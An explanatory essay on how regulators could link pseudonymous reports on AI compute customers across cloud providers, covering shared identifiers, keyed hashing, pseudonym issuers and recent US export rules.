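# Linking pseudonymous compute customers across cloud providers without a central identity database

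## Why reports on one customer from several clouds need to be joined

AI developers often rent computing power instead of buying it. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run data centres full of accelerators (chips built for AI work) and charge for them by the hour. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing, so people who want governments to monitor AI have examined these rentals closely. A regulator could require every provider to report its heavy users.

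Each cloud provider sees only its own sales, so a company that rents a moderate amount of computing power from each of three providers may be a very large user overall. A regulator will notice only if it can link the three reports, meaning recognise that they concern the same customer. Reports can be linked by name or, with more difficulty, by a pseudonym, a code that stands for the same company in every report and does not by itself reveal which company it is. Cryptographers, national identity offices and securities regulators have built such systems for other kinds of record. Nobody appears to have published a full design for customers of computing power, so most of the components have to come from those other fields.

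### What a provider already knows

To bill a customer, a provider needs a name and a record of how much compute the customer used. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) builds on that fact. "Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are before serving them, and the paper proposes that the US government place a similar duty on compute providers for the few customers who rent enough to train a leading model. The provider would collect the company's name, registered office and directors, a tax number or its equivalent, and details of the people who ultimately own it. Most companies already have this paperwork because their banks ask for it too.

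The amount of computing a customer uses is even easier to determine. Cloud customers pay by the chip-hour, and a provider that knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into a total number of arithmetic operations. For example, 4,500 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days at full speed. The provider doesn't need to see the customer's code or data to calculate this. Rentals this large also rarely surprise the provider, because they usually go through a sales team and a negotiated contract, as Egan and Heim point out.

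A year later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for providers in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Besides securing their data centres, providers would keep records for the government, verify what customers do, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use information they mostly already have to establish how much computing a job used and what type of job it was, such as a large training run or inference (the everyday running of a finished model). Providers can't determine finer details, such as which data went into the training, unless they can inspect the customer's code and data.

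So each provider can produce a decent report on each of its own customers. What it cannot report is what those customers do elsewhere.

### How a customer slips under a threshold

Suppose a legal duty applies to any customer that rents more than 10,000 accelerators. There are three providers, A, B and C, and three customers.

| Customer | Rents at A | Rents at B | Rents at C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
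| Company X | 4,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Company Y | 6,000 | – | – | 6,000 |
| Company Z | – | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Company X's combined rentals exceed the reporting threshold, but no single provider can tell. The largest single rental in the table belongs to Y, which is far below the threshold. With three providers, a customer could rent 30,000 accelerators, 10,000 from each, before any provider had something to report.

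Banks met the same problem decades ago, when some customers split their cash deposits across accounts and days to avoid the reports that banks had to file on transactions above $10,000. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim expected that a developer might similarly split a large computing project into pieces that each fall below the compute threshold. They thought a provider could catch one company posing as several customers on its own platform, as providers probably do already to enforce their terms of service. For a company that buys from several providers, they suggested that the providers share information.

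Egan and Heim give reasons to think that customers would seldom split their work across clouds. Training works best on one large cluster with fast connections between the chips, which a developer gives up by spreading its chips over several data centres. They also expected customers to fall into two groups, one far below the threshold and one well above it. But both points are about training in 2023, and inference and small experiments are much easier to divide than one big training run. A customer may also end up in X's position without trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, had ties to both Amazon's cloud and Google's. A company may use two providers because neither has enough chips free, or to get a better price.

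Lowering the threshold instead of linking reports would catch customers who have no duty. If a customer's total across three providers exceeds 10,000, at least one provider must supply more than 3,333, so a threshold of 3,333 at each provider would catch every such customer. It would catch X at both A and B, but it would also catch Y, which has no duty. The threshold would also have to fall again if a fourth provider opened.

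Collecting the figures without the names also doesn't help. The regulator would have two numbers from each provider: 4,500 and 6,000 from A, 3,500 and 2,000 from B, and 3,000 and 1,000 from C. There are eight ways to pick one number from each pair, and four of them add up to more than 10,000, but only one of those four corresponds to a real company. To find it, the regulator needs some mark on the reports that shows which numbers belong to the same company.

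### The law at the end of 2026

For a long time, US export controls did not cover rented computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over the cloud was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

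A 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify who opens accounts with them, as a measure against foreign hackers. A second order, in October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. In January 2025, Harrell (2025), writing on US–China data policy, still described the requirements as a draft. President Trump revoked the second order that month, and it is unclear whether Commerce has since finished or dropped the rule. Even in force, the rule would have required each provider to identify only its own foreign customers, which is necessary for linking reports but not sufficient. Export licensing now includes customer checks too. A January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China and Macau requires the recipient of the chips to screen its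 own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

The bigger change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. The stated aim is to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American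 Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres must look into who owns and controls their customers, and those that already serve such companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). In US export law, a chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length makes the speeds roughly comparable. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 10,000 accelerators in the invented example. Egan and Heim wanted to count the operations accumulated over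 the life of a project, whereas TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use at one moment. One can add up either across providers, but with TPP the reports have to cover the same dates.

The rule is less clear about whose use counts toward the 12 million. Its preamble describes computing power supplied "to or for an entity" in the listed places, which suggests a separate count for each customer, but a few lines later it uses "companies", which could mean a single count for all of them. Commentators are also split. Wiley's lawyers write "to an entity", while *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, use "companies". Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers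 from the rest. That advice fits a single count better but does not prove it.

On either reading, computing power seems to be added up only within one operation. The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two unrelated competitors would not normally fit that description. A Chinese company with 8 million TPP at each of them would have 16 million in all, but neither data centre would pass the threshold on its account. Company X's situation is therefore possible under the newest rule in the field.

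### A register of names, and what to have instead

A regulator could find X quickly by keeping a central register of customers. Every provider would report its customers' names and how much each one rents, and a clerk could find X with a spreadsheet. If two providers spelled X's name differently, the clerk could call them to check. This would be simpler than any cryptographic scheme, and mistakes would be easier to correct.

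A central register would have to contain many companies, because the regulator cannot know beforehand which small rentals will turn out to be parts of a large one. Providers would have to report all rentals, or at least those above some low floor. Y and Z would be in the register along with X, though neither has any duty under the law. The register could also reveal what companies are planning. A sudden order for thousands of accelerators suggests that a new model is on the way, so a record of every such order would be a valuable target for theft.

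Some of Egan and Heim's worries apply to a register, though they were not writing about one as such. They expected the industry to fight any requirement that greatly reduced customers' privacy. They also warned that US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other about their buyers. They thought this obstacle might be overcome, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats would be unlikely to cause antitrust trouble. They asked for similar guidance on computing, and suggested in a single sentence, without working out how it would apply, that private set intersection could help. This protocol lets parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

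A government-run register would ease the antitrust worry, since no provider would see another's list, but it would increase the worry about foreign cooperation. Heim and colleagues note that this kind of oversight needs other countries to take part, and that other governments will have their own concerns about data centres spread around the world. A foreign company may not want the US government to hold its name and rental records.

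How much pseudonyms matter depends on what happens to customers above the threshold. If the regulator will learn X's name anyway through a separate legal step, pseudonyms do little for X except delay this. They mainly protect Y and Z, and in most versions of the scheme there would be far more companies like Y and Z than like X. Someone who thinks it harmless for a government to hold a list of ordinary cloud customers will see little point in using pseudonyms.

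For everyone else, the regulator should be able to tell whether any two reports concern the same customer, but not which company that customer is from the codes on the reports. No provider should learn anything about another provider's customers, including whether one of its own customers also rents elsewhere. For example, B should not find out that X is a customer of A, since B's sales staff would like to have that information.

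Under this arrangement the regulator still sees the amounts, and a joined set of amounts can sometimes identify a company even without its name. The last condition also leaks information, because once the regulator tells B that its customer with 3,500 accelerators has gone over 10,000 in total, B knows that the customer has more than 6,500 elsewhere. No pseudonym can prevent that, so the regulator has to be careful whom it tells.

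### Hashes, keys and secret powers

The simplest tool for making pseudonyms is a hash, a public function that turns any input into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash, always produces 256 bits. The same input gives the same code on every computer. Changing one digit of the input produces a code that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the function.

If each provider replaces customer X's name on its report with a hash of X's company registration number, the regulator receives three identical codes. It can then link the reports and add 4,500, 3,500 and 3,000 to find that one customer has 11,000. This assumes that all three providers hold the same number for X, which they may not if X has registered companies in several countries.

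Hashing registration numbers does not keep them secret. If the numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million of them, so the regulator can hash every one on a laptop in about a minute, store the results in a table, and look up X's code. This is called a dictionary attack, and it works even if the hash function has no flaw, because the attacker never has to reverse it. A longer code would not help, because there would still be only 100 million possible inputs.

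It does help to include a secret key, a long random number, in the calculation along with the registration number. A function that takes such a key is called a keyed function if its outputs look random to anyone without the key. With the same key, X's number still produces the same code each time, so reports on X can still be linked. But the regulator can no longer build its table, because it would first have to guess the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values.

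One kind of keyed function turns up again and again in this field, because it lets people do more than compute codes. It works by raising a number to a secret power in modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by some fixed number. Modulo 23, for instance, 4 × 16 is 64, and 64 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so 4 × 16 = 18. The successive powers of 4 modulo 23 are these:

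| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 4, modulo 23 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 6 |

The eleventh power is 1 again, and the row repeats from there. Exponents therefore count modulo 11, so 4^13 is the same as 4^2, or 16. Multiplying any two of these eleven numbers gives another of the eleven, and mathematicians call such a closed set a group.

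Now let a hash send each company's registration number to some member of the group, say X's to 3, Y's to 8 and Z's to 13. Let the secret key be the exponent 3. Then

- X's pseudonym is 3^3 = 27, which is 4 modulo 23;
- Y's is 8^3 = 512, which is 6;
- Z's is 13^3 = 2,197, which is 12.

Provider A reports 4,500 for customer 4 and 6,000 for customer 6 to the regulator. Provider B reports 3,500 for customer 4 and 2,000 for customer 12, and provider C reports 3,000 for customer 4 and 1,000 for customer 12. The regulator adds the three figures for customer 4 and gets 11,000, without having the customer's name.

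An ordinary keyed function could have done the same, but raising a number to a secret power has two properties that such a function lacks. First, anyone who knows the key can reverse the operation. Raising to the fourth power reverses raising to the third, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. X's pseudonym 4 becomes 4^4 = 256, which is 3 modulo 23, the number X started with. Every exponent from 1 to 10 has such a partner, because 11 is prime. Second, two keys can be applied in either order with the same result. Suppose one party has the key 3 and another has the key 5. If the first party goes first, X's 3 becomes 4 and then 4^5, which is 12 modulo 23. If the second goes first, 3 becomes 3^5, which is 13, and then 13^3, which is again 12. Two parties can therefore compute the same code for the same company without showing each other their keys.

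A group of eleven numbers gives no protection, because anyone who sees 3 turn into 4 can try all ten keys in their head. Real systems use groups with around 10^77 members, where no publicly known method can find the key on an ordinary computer, although a large enough quantum computer could. But even in a group that large, anyone who has the key can hash all 100 million registration numbers, raise each hash to the power of the key, and match the results to the reports to identify the customers. The regulator therefore must not have the key, and a provider that had it could identify the customer in any report it received.

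## Finding an identifier that every provider holds

The regulator could add up Company X's accelerators because all three providers had computed their codes from the same registration number. Every linking technique depends on a shared identifier like this. However the parties compute the codes, two codes match only if their inputs are identical to the last character. If provider A enters 12-3456789 and provider B enters 123456789, the regulator counts one customer as two, and cannot tell from the codes that the inputs differ only by a hyphen.

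US stockbrokers already face this problem. They send coded customer numbers to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to follow investors' trades from broker to broker. The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) require brokers to keep the hyphens, so they must enter a US company's tax number as two digits, a hyphen and seven digits. The system does not check the format of foreign numbers, so a stray space in one could make a single investor appear as two.

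Ideally, every provider would already hold the shared identifier, and each customer would have exactly one. None of the candidates quite manages this.

| Identifier | Who issues it | Who has one | Can a customer have several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax number | National tax authorities | Nearly every business, in the countries where it pays tax | Yes, often one per country |
| Company registration number | National or state company registers | Every incorporated company | Usually one, but foreign branches may get their own |
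| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Organisations accredited by a global foundation | Mostly companies and funds active in financial markets | No, one per legal entity |
| Bank account or card number | Banks | Nearly every paying customer | Yes, any number |
| Passport number | National governments | Individuals only | Yes, with two nationalities or after a renewal |

### Comparing the candidates

Tax numbers work well inside one country. In the United States, the tax authority gives companies a nine-digit Employer Identification Number, which most providers there would have a reason to ask for. But a company that pays tax in both the United States and Germany has a number in each, so two providers may have recorded different ones. Some organisations hold several even within the United States. The audit trail's specifications accept three special kinds of employer number, for intermediaries,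 partnerships and trusts that withhold tax on behalf of others.

A company gets its registration number when it is founded, so coverage is hardly a problem. But the numbers are unique only within one register. Two companies in different countries can have the same number, and so can two companies in different US states, because the United States has no national register. The providers would therefore have to put the register's name in front of the number before computing the code.

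Payment details are probably the worst choice, even though every provider has them. A company can pay each provider from a different account, cards expire, and one head office may pay the bills of a dozen separate companies. Passports matter only for individuals, who rarely rent thousands of accelerators. Passports also expire. Under the audit trail's specifications, if a customer's passport has expired and they show the broker a driving licence instead, the broker may compute a new code from the licence but must report the replacement for all of that customer's accounts.

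The LEI is the only candidate designed to identify the same company anywhere in the world. It is a 20-character code that companies obtain from issuers such as Bloomberg or the London Stock Exchange. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. *The LEI in Numbers*, by GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), reports over 3.1 million active LEIs in the second quarter of 2026.

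An LEI still counts as active if its holder hasn't renewed it. Holders are supposed to renew every year, when the issuer rechecks their details, but many don't. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q1 2026* (2026), about 1.87 million of the 3.02 million LEIs then active were up to date. China, which has about 101,000 LEIs, had the highest rate of non-renewal, at 97.7%. A lapsed LEI is still useful for linking because it keeps the same 20 characters, although the address and ownership details recorded under it go stale.

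LEIs are also public. Anyone can download the full list with company names, so an LEI on a report practically names the company, and a dictionary attack on hashed LEIs would need only about 3.35 million guesses, counting retired codes. In January 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the audit trail keep collecting LEIs in readable form, partly because they help regulators identify companies whose names brokers no longer report. It dropped that requirement in March.

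The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that about 580 million companies use the D-U-N-S Number, a commercial code from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet. That is nearly two hundred times the number of active LEIs, but a regulator that chose the D-U-N-S Number would depend on one private firm's database.

### How many companies have a usable number

The audit trail is a rare source of data on how well these numbers cover a real population of customers. The exchanges that run it supplied the following counts, published in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). The counts include legal entities (companies, funds and other organisations) but not individual investors.

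| Identifiers held | US entities | Foreign entities |
|---|---|---|
| LEI and US tax number | 37,627 | 2,391 |
| US tax number only | 4,206,045 | 169 |
| LEI only | 0 | 33,730 |
| Neither | 0 | 107,503 |
| Total | 4,243,672 | 143,793 |

The tax number is enough to identify US entities, and the LEI adds nothing because fewer than 1% of them have one. Among foreign entities, about 25% have an LEI, 2% have a US tax number, and three quarters have neither.

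All of them still have a code in the audit trail, because brokers can fall back on other documents. The specifications rank the options for a foreign company with no US tax number: first a registration or tax number from its own country, then an LEI, then any other government-issued number. The ranking makes two brokers more likely to pick the same identifier, but only if both have collected it. If one broker has only the LEI and another has the home registration number, the same company will end up with two codes.

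The foreign column matters most for computing power, because the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, and a US tax number will seldom help identify them. The figures may not carry over exactly to compute customers. A company that rents thousands of accelerators is probably larger and better documented than the average foreign fund with a US brokerage account. But LEIs spread mainly because financial regulators required them, so an AI developer that never trades securities may not have one.

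A regulator could fix much of this by requiring an LEI for any rental above some threshold. India's central bank made the LEI compulsory in March 2026 for everyone in the financial markets it regulates, and in the following quarter LEIs grew faster in India than in any other jurisdiction, by 7.1%, as Kech reports. There are far fewer large customers for accelerators than participants in India's financial markets. Requiring LEIs seems more promising than any method of matching customers who have no common identifier.

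### Subsidiaries, owners and resellers

Even an identifier with perfect coverage would identify a legal entity, and one business may consist of many. A subsidiary (a company that another company controls) and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain) each have their own registration number, tax number and LEI. Exact matching therefore can't link accounts held by different legal entities in the same business, whether or not the business separated them to avoid being linked.

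Suppose X rents from C through a subsidiary that employs its staff abroad, and the subsidiary's registration number hashes to 2 in the modulo-23 example. With the secret exponent 3, the subsidiary's pseudonym is 2^3 = 8, while X's remains 4. The regulator now sees 8,000 accelerators for customer 4 and 3,000 for customer 8, neither above 10,000.

The regulator has missed X if the law places the duty on the group, but has the right answer if the duty falls on each company separately. This example assumes the duty falls on the group, because coverage under the Commerce rule already depends on a company's ultimate parent. Provider C then has to report a second pseudonym, computed from the parent's number. A company with no parent uses its own number for both pseudonyms.

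| Provider | Accelerators | Customer's pseudonym | Ultimate parent's pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3,500 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3,000 | 8 | 4 |

Adding by the last column gives 11,000 again.

This works only if C knows who the parent is, and C can't always find that in public data. LEI holders have to report their parents, but in GLEIF's figures for early 2026 only 4% named a direct parent that has an LEI itself. Another 4% had a parent without one, 3% had information that was not public, and 89% reported no parent. The 89% is partly due to the accounting definition of a parent, which is roughly a company that includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. A company that belongs to one person, or to several investors none of whom consolidates it, has no parent under this definition. Where a company did name a direct parent with an LEI, the LEI issuers had fully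 corroborated 51% of the relationships and had only the company's own statement for 43%. A provider would have to ask its customers and look at documents, and keep asking, because the parent's pseudonym changes when somebody buys the company.

A company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it. If one person owns two companies directly, the companies have no common parent, and a regulator can link them only through a code for that person, computed from a passport or national identity number. But a company may have several beneficial owners, and sharing an investor doesn't make two companies one business. If someone held a 25% stake in each of two rival AI developers, the code would link the developers, and the regulator would wrongly count their accelerators together. A shared owner code is therefore better used as a reason to look more closely at two companies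 than as a basis for combining their totals.

Resellers cause a different problem. A reseller rents accelerators in bulk and sublets them, so the provider may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. If C sells 3,000 accelerators to a reseller that passes them to X, C's report lists them under the reseller's pseudonym. The reseller may then look like a very large user, and X may look smaller than it is. The obvious remedy is to treat the reseller as a provider and have it report its own customers. The regulator would then have to avoid counting the same chips twice, once under the reseller and once under X. The Commerce rule covers "indirect access" to computing power but leaves open who would report the customer at the end of the chain.

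### Matching on names

Where two providers hold no common number, they still have the customer's name, but names are poor inputs for a hash because the same name can be written in different ways. Provider A may have "Tarvik Computing Ltd." on file and provider B "TARVIK COMPUTING LIMITED". The providers can agree to normalise names first, by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and legal forms such as "Ltd" or "GmbH". Both then have "tarvik computing", and the codes match. But normalising only handles variations that somebody has anticipated. It won't catch a typing mistake, or a name that two clerks have transliterated differently from another alphabet.

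For those cases, one can measure how similar two names are. A common method splits each name into pairs of neighbouring letters, so "Tarvik" becomes ta, ar, rv, vi and ik. The score is twice the number of pairs the names share, divided by the total number of pairs in both names. Identical names score 1, and names that share no pairs score 0.

Suppose X's name is Tarvik, but C's staff have written it as "Tarwick". Company Z, which has nothing to do with X, is Tarvin.

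- Tarvik and Tarwick have five and six pairs and share two, so they score 4/11, or 0.36.
- Tarvik and Tarvin have five pairs each and share four, so they score 8/10, or 0.80.

The names of the two different companies are far more alike than the two spellings of one company's name. The regulator has to choose a similarity score above which it treats names as the same, and no cutoff sorts both pairs correctly.

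| Lowest score that counts as a match | Names joined | Total accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Tarvik at A and B | 8,000 |
| 0.7 | Tarvik and Tarvin | 11,000 |
| 0.3 | Tarvik, Tarvin and Tarwick | 14,000 |

At 0.9 the regulator misses a match. X's 3,000 accelerators at C are counted separately under "Tarwick", so X appears to be below the threshold and the regulator doesn't enforce its duty. Nobody has a reason to check again, because nothing in the record suggests a missed match.

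At 0.7 there is also a false match. The total happens to equal X's true total, but 3,000 of the 11,000 accelerators are Z's. When the regulator tries to identify this large customer, Z may lose its anonymity and have to explain itself, although it has no duty at all. False matches tend to come to light once somebody asks the providers, but they can be numerous. Ten thousand customers form about 50 million pairs, so a method that wrongly joins one pair in 100,000 would produce 500 false matches.

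The regulator also needs a way to compute such scores without seeing the letters. Ordinary hashes don't work for this because the hashes of Tarvik and Tarvin look unrelated. The best-known alternative is the Bloom filter, which starts as a row of, say, 1,000 zeros. The provider runs each letter pair through two hash functions. Each function gives a position in the row, and the provider writes a 1 there. If no positions coincide by chance, the five pairs in each name produce ten ones, and eight of these are in the same positions for both names. The regulator can compare the rows and get 0.80 again.

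Unfortunately, the rows reveal a lot about the names. In *Options for encoding names for data linking*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2018) advised Australia's statistics office on how to encode census names, and rejected Bloom filters as a way to protect privacy. They pointed out that the tolerance for misspellings comes from the letter pairs, not the filter. If the hash functions are public, the rows are open to the same dictionary attack as plain hashes. In a seminar at the statistics office, Culnane and colleagues used a directory of Australian names to recover a volunteer's name from its hash in a few seconds.

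A secret key stops that attack but doesn't stop a second one, which works because similar names must still produce similar rows for the method to be useful. An attacker with thousands of rows can count how often each position holds a 1 and compare the counts with how often each letter pair occurs in real names. The most common pairs are the easiest to match to positions, and the attacker can use them to work out the rest. Cryptanalysts have recovered many personal names this way without the key. Company names may be even easier to recover, since the registers are public and words like "technologies" are common.

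Culnane and colleagues point out that anyone who can match names against their codes can also reverse the codes, so no encoding of names fully prevents this. If many names share each code, a code no longer identifies a single name, but this harms honest linking as much as it hinders the attacker.

A better fallback is to use several exact-match codes. Culnane and colleagues describe a method, similar to one at the UK's statistics office, that computes keyed codes from different combinations of a person's details. Providers could do the same for companies, with one code from the tax number, another from the LEI and another from the normalised name and postcode. The regulator would link two reports if any of these codes matched. A misspelled name would change only one of them.

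### Digital identities for companies

Typing errors would matter less if customers could give every provider the same number in a signed digital form. GLEIF has built such a credential, the verifiable LEI, which a company can present and anyone can check cryptographically. According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, a company must already have an ordinary LEI before it can apply to an approved issuer. The 107,503 foreign entities in the audit trail that have neither an LEI nor a US tax number would therefore need to get an LEI before they could use the credential.

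Six issuers joined the network in 2025, according to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*, and FF News' *GLEIF Confirms the Shanghai Electronic Certification Authority* reports the approval of another issuer in China. Chinese companies could therefore get the credential at home, which is useful because the Commerce rule is aimed at companies like them.

The European Union is working on a business wallet that companies could use to prove their identity and exchange official documents in all member states. The European Commission adopted the proposal on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its position in June 2026. It wants stricter conditions for the firms that supply wallets, and would give authorities up to 60 days instead of 30 to review their applications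 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*). The draft passed a first vote in the European Parliament in September (MLex, *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval*, 2026). EU leaders had asked for a final agreement before the end of the year, but in early December the wallet still appears to be a proposal.

Either system would make it harder for a customer to give a provider a false number, and the provider would not have to type the number in, but neither would link the companies in a corporate group by itself. X's subsidiary would present its own valid credential to C, and C would still report 3,000 accelerators for customer 8 unless it also asked for the parent's number.

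## Keyed pseudonyms issued by a third party

Suppose every provider has the right tax number for each of its American customers and writes it in the same format. If they report plain hashes of those numbers, the regulator can link the reports, but it can also recover the numbers with a dictionary attack.

### How quickly a plain hash fails

A US employer number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports hashing speeds measured by the password-security company Specops. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could hash every possible employer number in 0.04 seconds. The H200, a type of accelerator that AI developers rent, would take 0.07 seconds. Finding matches among the reported codes would take longer than computing the hashes, but still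 not long.

The providers could choose a slower hash, such as bcrypt, which was designed to be slow. In Specops's tests, the RTX 5090 computed only about 305,000 bcrypt hashes a second. At that rate, trying a billion employer numbers would take 55 minutes, and the providers could adjust bcrypt's settings to stretch that to years. But an attacker rarely has to try every number. Listed US companies print their employer numbers on the cover of their annual reports. A regulator that suspects a heavy user is one of 500 well-known companies needs only 500 guesses, and a hash slow enough to prevent that would also be too slow for the providers to use.

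Culnane and colleagues put the minimum for safety at 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38, whereas a billion is only about 2^30. In *ScrambleDB*, a paper on running pseudonyms as a service, Lehmann (2019) mentions businesses that already exploit this weakness, charging four cents to reverse each hashed email address.

### Who holds the key

The remedy is a keyed function, commonly HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), which is built from an ordinary hash. HMAC hashes the secret key together with a message, then hashes the result together with the key again. The second pass is needed with SHA-256 because, after only one, someone with the code for one message could work out the code for a longer message that begins with it, without knowing the key.

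For a customer's pseudonym, the message consists of the shared identifier and a label for the period in which the pseudonym is valid:

pseudonym = HMAC(key, identifier, period)

The message might be "US tax number, 12-3456789, fourth quarter of 2026".

In the simplest arrangement, every provider has the key, computes its own customers' pseudonyms and sends them to the regulator with the amounts, so there is no third party to pay or trust. But the key can leak from any provider, and Lehmann objects that one corrupted source is enough to make all the pseudonyms useless. Culnane and colleagues found that people often overlook how much depends on the key. Several papers on matching records reject encryption because somebody with the key can decrypt, and then recommend HMAC, which has the same weakness.

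Alternatively, a third party, the issuer, keeps the key and computes every pseudonym. For X's rental at provider A, this would work as follows.

1. A checks X's documents and records its employer number.
2. A sends the number to the issuer over an encrypted connection, without mentioning how much X rents.
3. The issuer computes the HMAC code for the current quarter and returns it to A.
4. A sends the regulator the code and the figure of 4,500 accelerators.

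B and C do the same with 3,500 and 3,000, and the regulator adds up the three reports with the same code to get 11,000. The issuer knows that X rents from A, B and C but not how much, while the regulator knows the amounts but not that the customer is X.

| | Every provider has the key | Only the issuer has the key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can turn codes back into identifiers? | Any provider, or anyone who steals the key from one | The issuer, or anyone who steals the key from it |
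| Who sees which providers a company uses? | Nobody, as long as the key doesn't leak | The issuer |
| What happens when a provider leaves the scheme? | All the others need a new key | The issuer closes its account |
| What happens if the issuer's computers fail? | Nothing, as there is no issuer | Providers can't get new pseudonyms |

The issuer sees every identifier, but unlike a central register, it doesn't need to store them. When B asks about X, the issuer computes the code afresh from the key and the number B has just sent. *PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system for pseudonyms in security logs, also considers choosing each pseudonym at random. A dictionary attack can't work on a random code because the code has no connection to the identifier. But the issuer then needs a central identity database, a table of all identifiers and their codes, to give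 X the same code twice.

Outsiders can't easily check that an issuer deletes the identifiers it receives. Cryptographers have developed ways to issue pseudonyms without the issuer seeing the identifier, and to split the key among several organisations. In the US audit trail for securities trades, brokers transform the tax number before a central system computes the final identifier.

Even if the issuer is honest, information can leak in two ways. First, A and B both receive X's code, so they can find their shared customers by comparing lists. To prevent this, the issuer can encrypt the code so that only the regulator can read it, and mix in a random number so that A's and B's copies look different. A then forwards its encrypted copy to the regulator. Lehmann's system separates the roles in a similar way, so that a data source never learns the pseudonyms it requests.

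Second, if the providers do see the codes, a provider can use the issuer to run a dictionary attack by submitting numbers that don't belong to its customers. At 1,000 requests a second, it could go through all the employer numbers in under 12 days. The issuer should limit requests, since a provider with 5,000 customers has no good reason to ask for a million pseudonyms. A limit won't stop a provider from asking about a particular customer of a rival, though, so the issuer also needs the right to ask for evidence that the customer relationship exists.

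### Pseudonym periods

The period in the formula determines how long a customer keeps the same pseudonym. When the period changes from "fourth quarter of 2026" to "first quarter of 2027", HMAC produces a code that looks unrelated to the old one. The regulator can join all of X's reports within each quarter, but it can't tell from the codes alone that the customer with 11,000 accelerators in December is also the customer with 11,000 in January.

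Changing the codes every quarter limits the damage when somebody recognises a customer. Suppose a newspaper reports that X rented 4,500 accelerators from A in December, and the regulator's staff recognise the figure. They now know X's code for that quarter and can follow three months of its rentals. If the code were permanent, they could follow all of X's rentals since the scheme began, and all its future ones.

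Using a new label each quarter doesn't help if someone steals the key, because the thief can compute the codes for every past quarter too. The issuer can prevent this by choosing a new key each quarter and destroying the old one, but it then can't help with lawful questions about old reports.

The main drawback of short periods is that they split long projects. Suppose a legal duty applies to any project that uses more than 5 × 10^25 operations. X runs its 11,000 accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations a second, for 60 days from 1 December.

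| Period | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 31 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 29 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Whole project | 60 | 5.7 × 10^25 |

The regulator sees two customers, both far below the threshold. If X had started on 1 January, the regulator would have caught the project. Quarterly pseudonyms would hide a 60-day project of this size about half the time if it started on a random day, and yearly pseudonyms would hide it about one time in eight. A company that wanted to avoid the duty would choose a starting date that made its pseudonym change partway through the project.

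This problem mostly disappears if the law counts how much hardware a customer has at one moment. X has 11,000 accelerators in both December and January, so it exceeds a threshold of 10,000 in both quarters. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 counts hardware, so a regulator with that type of threshold could change pseudonyms fairly often with little downside.

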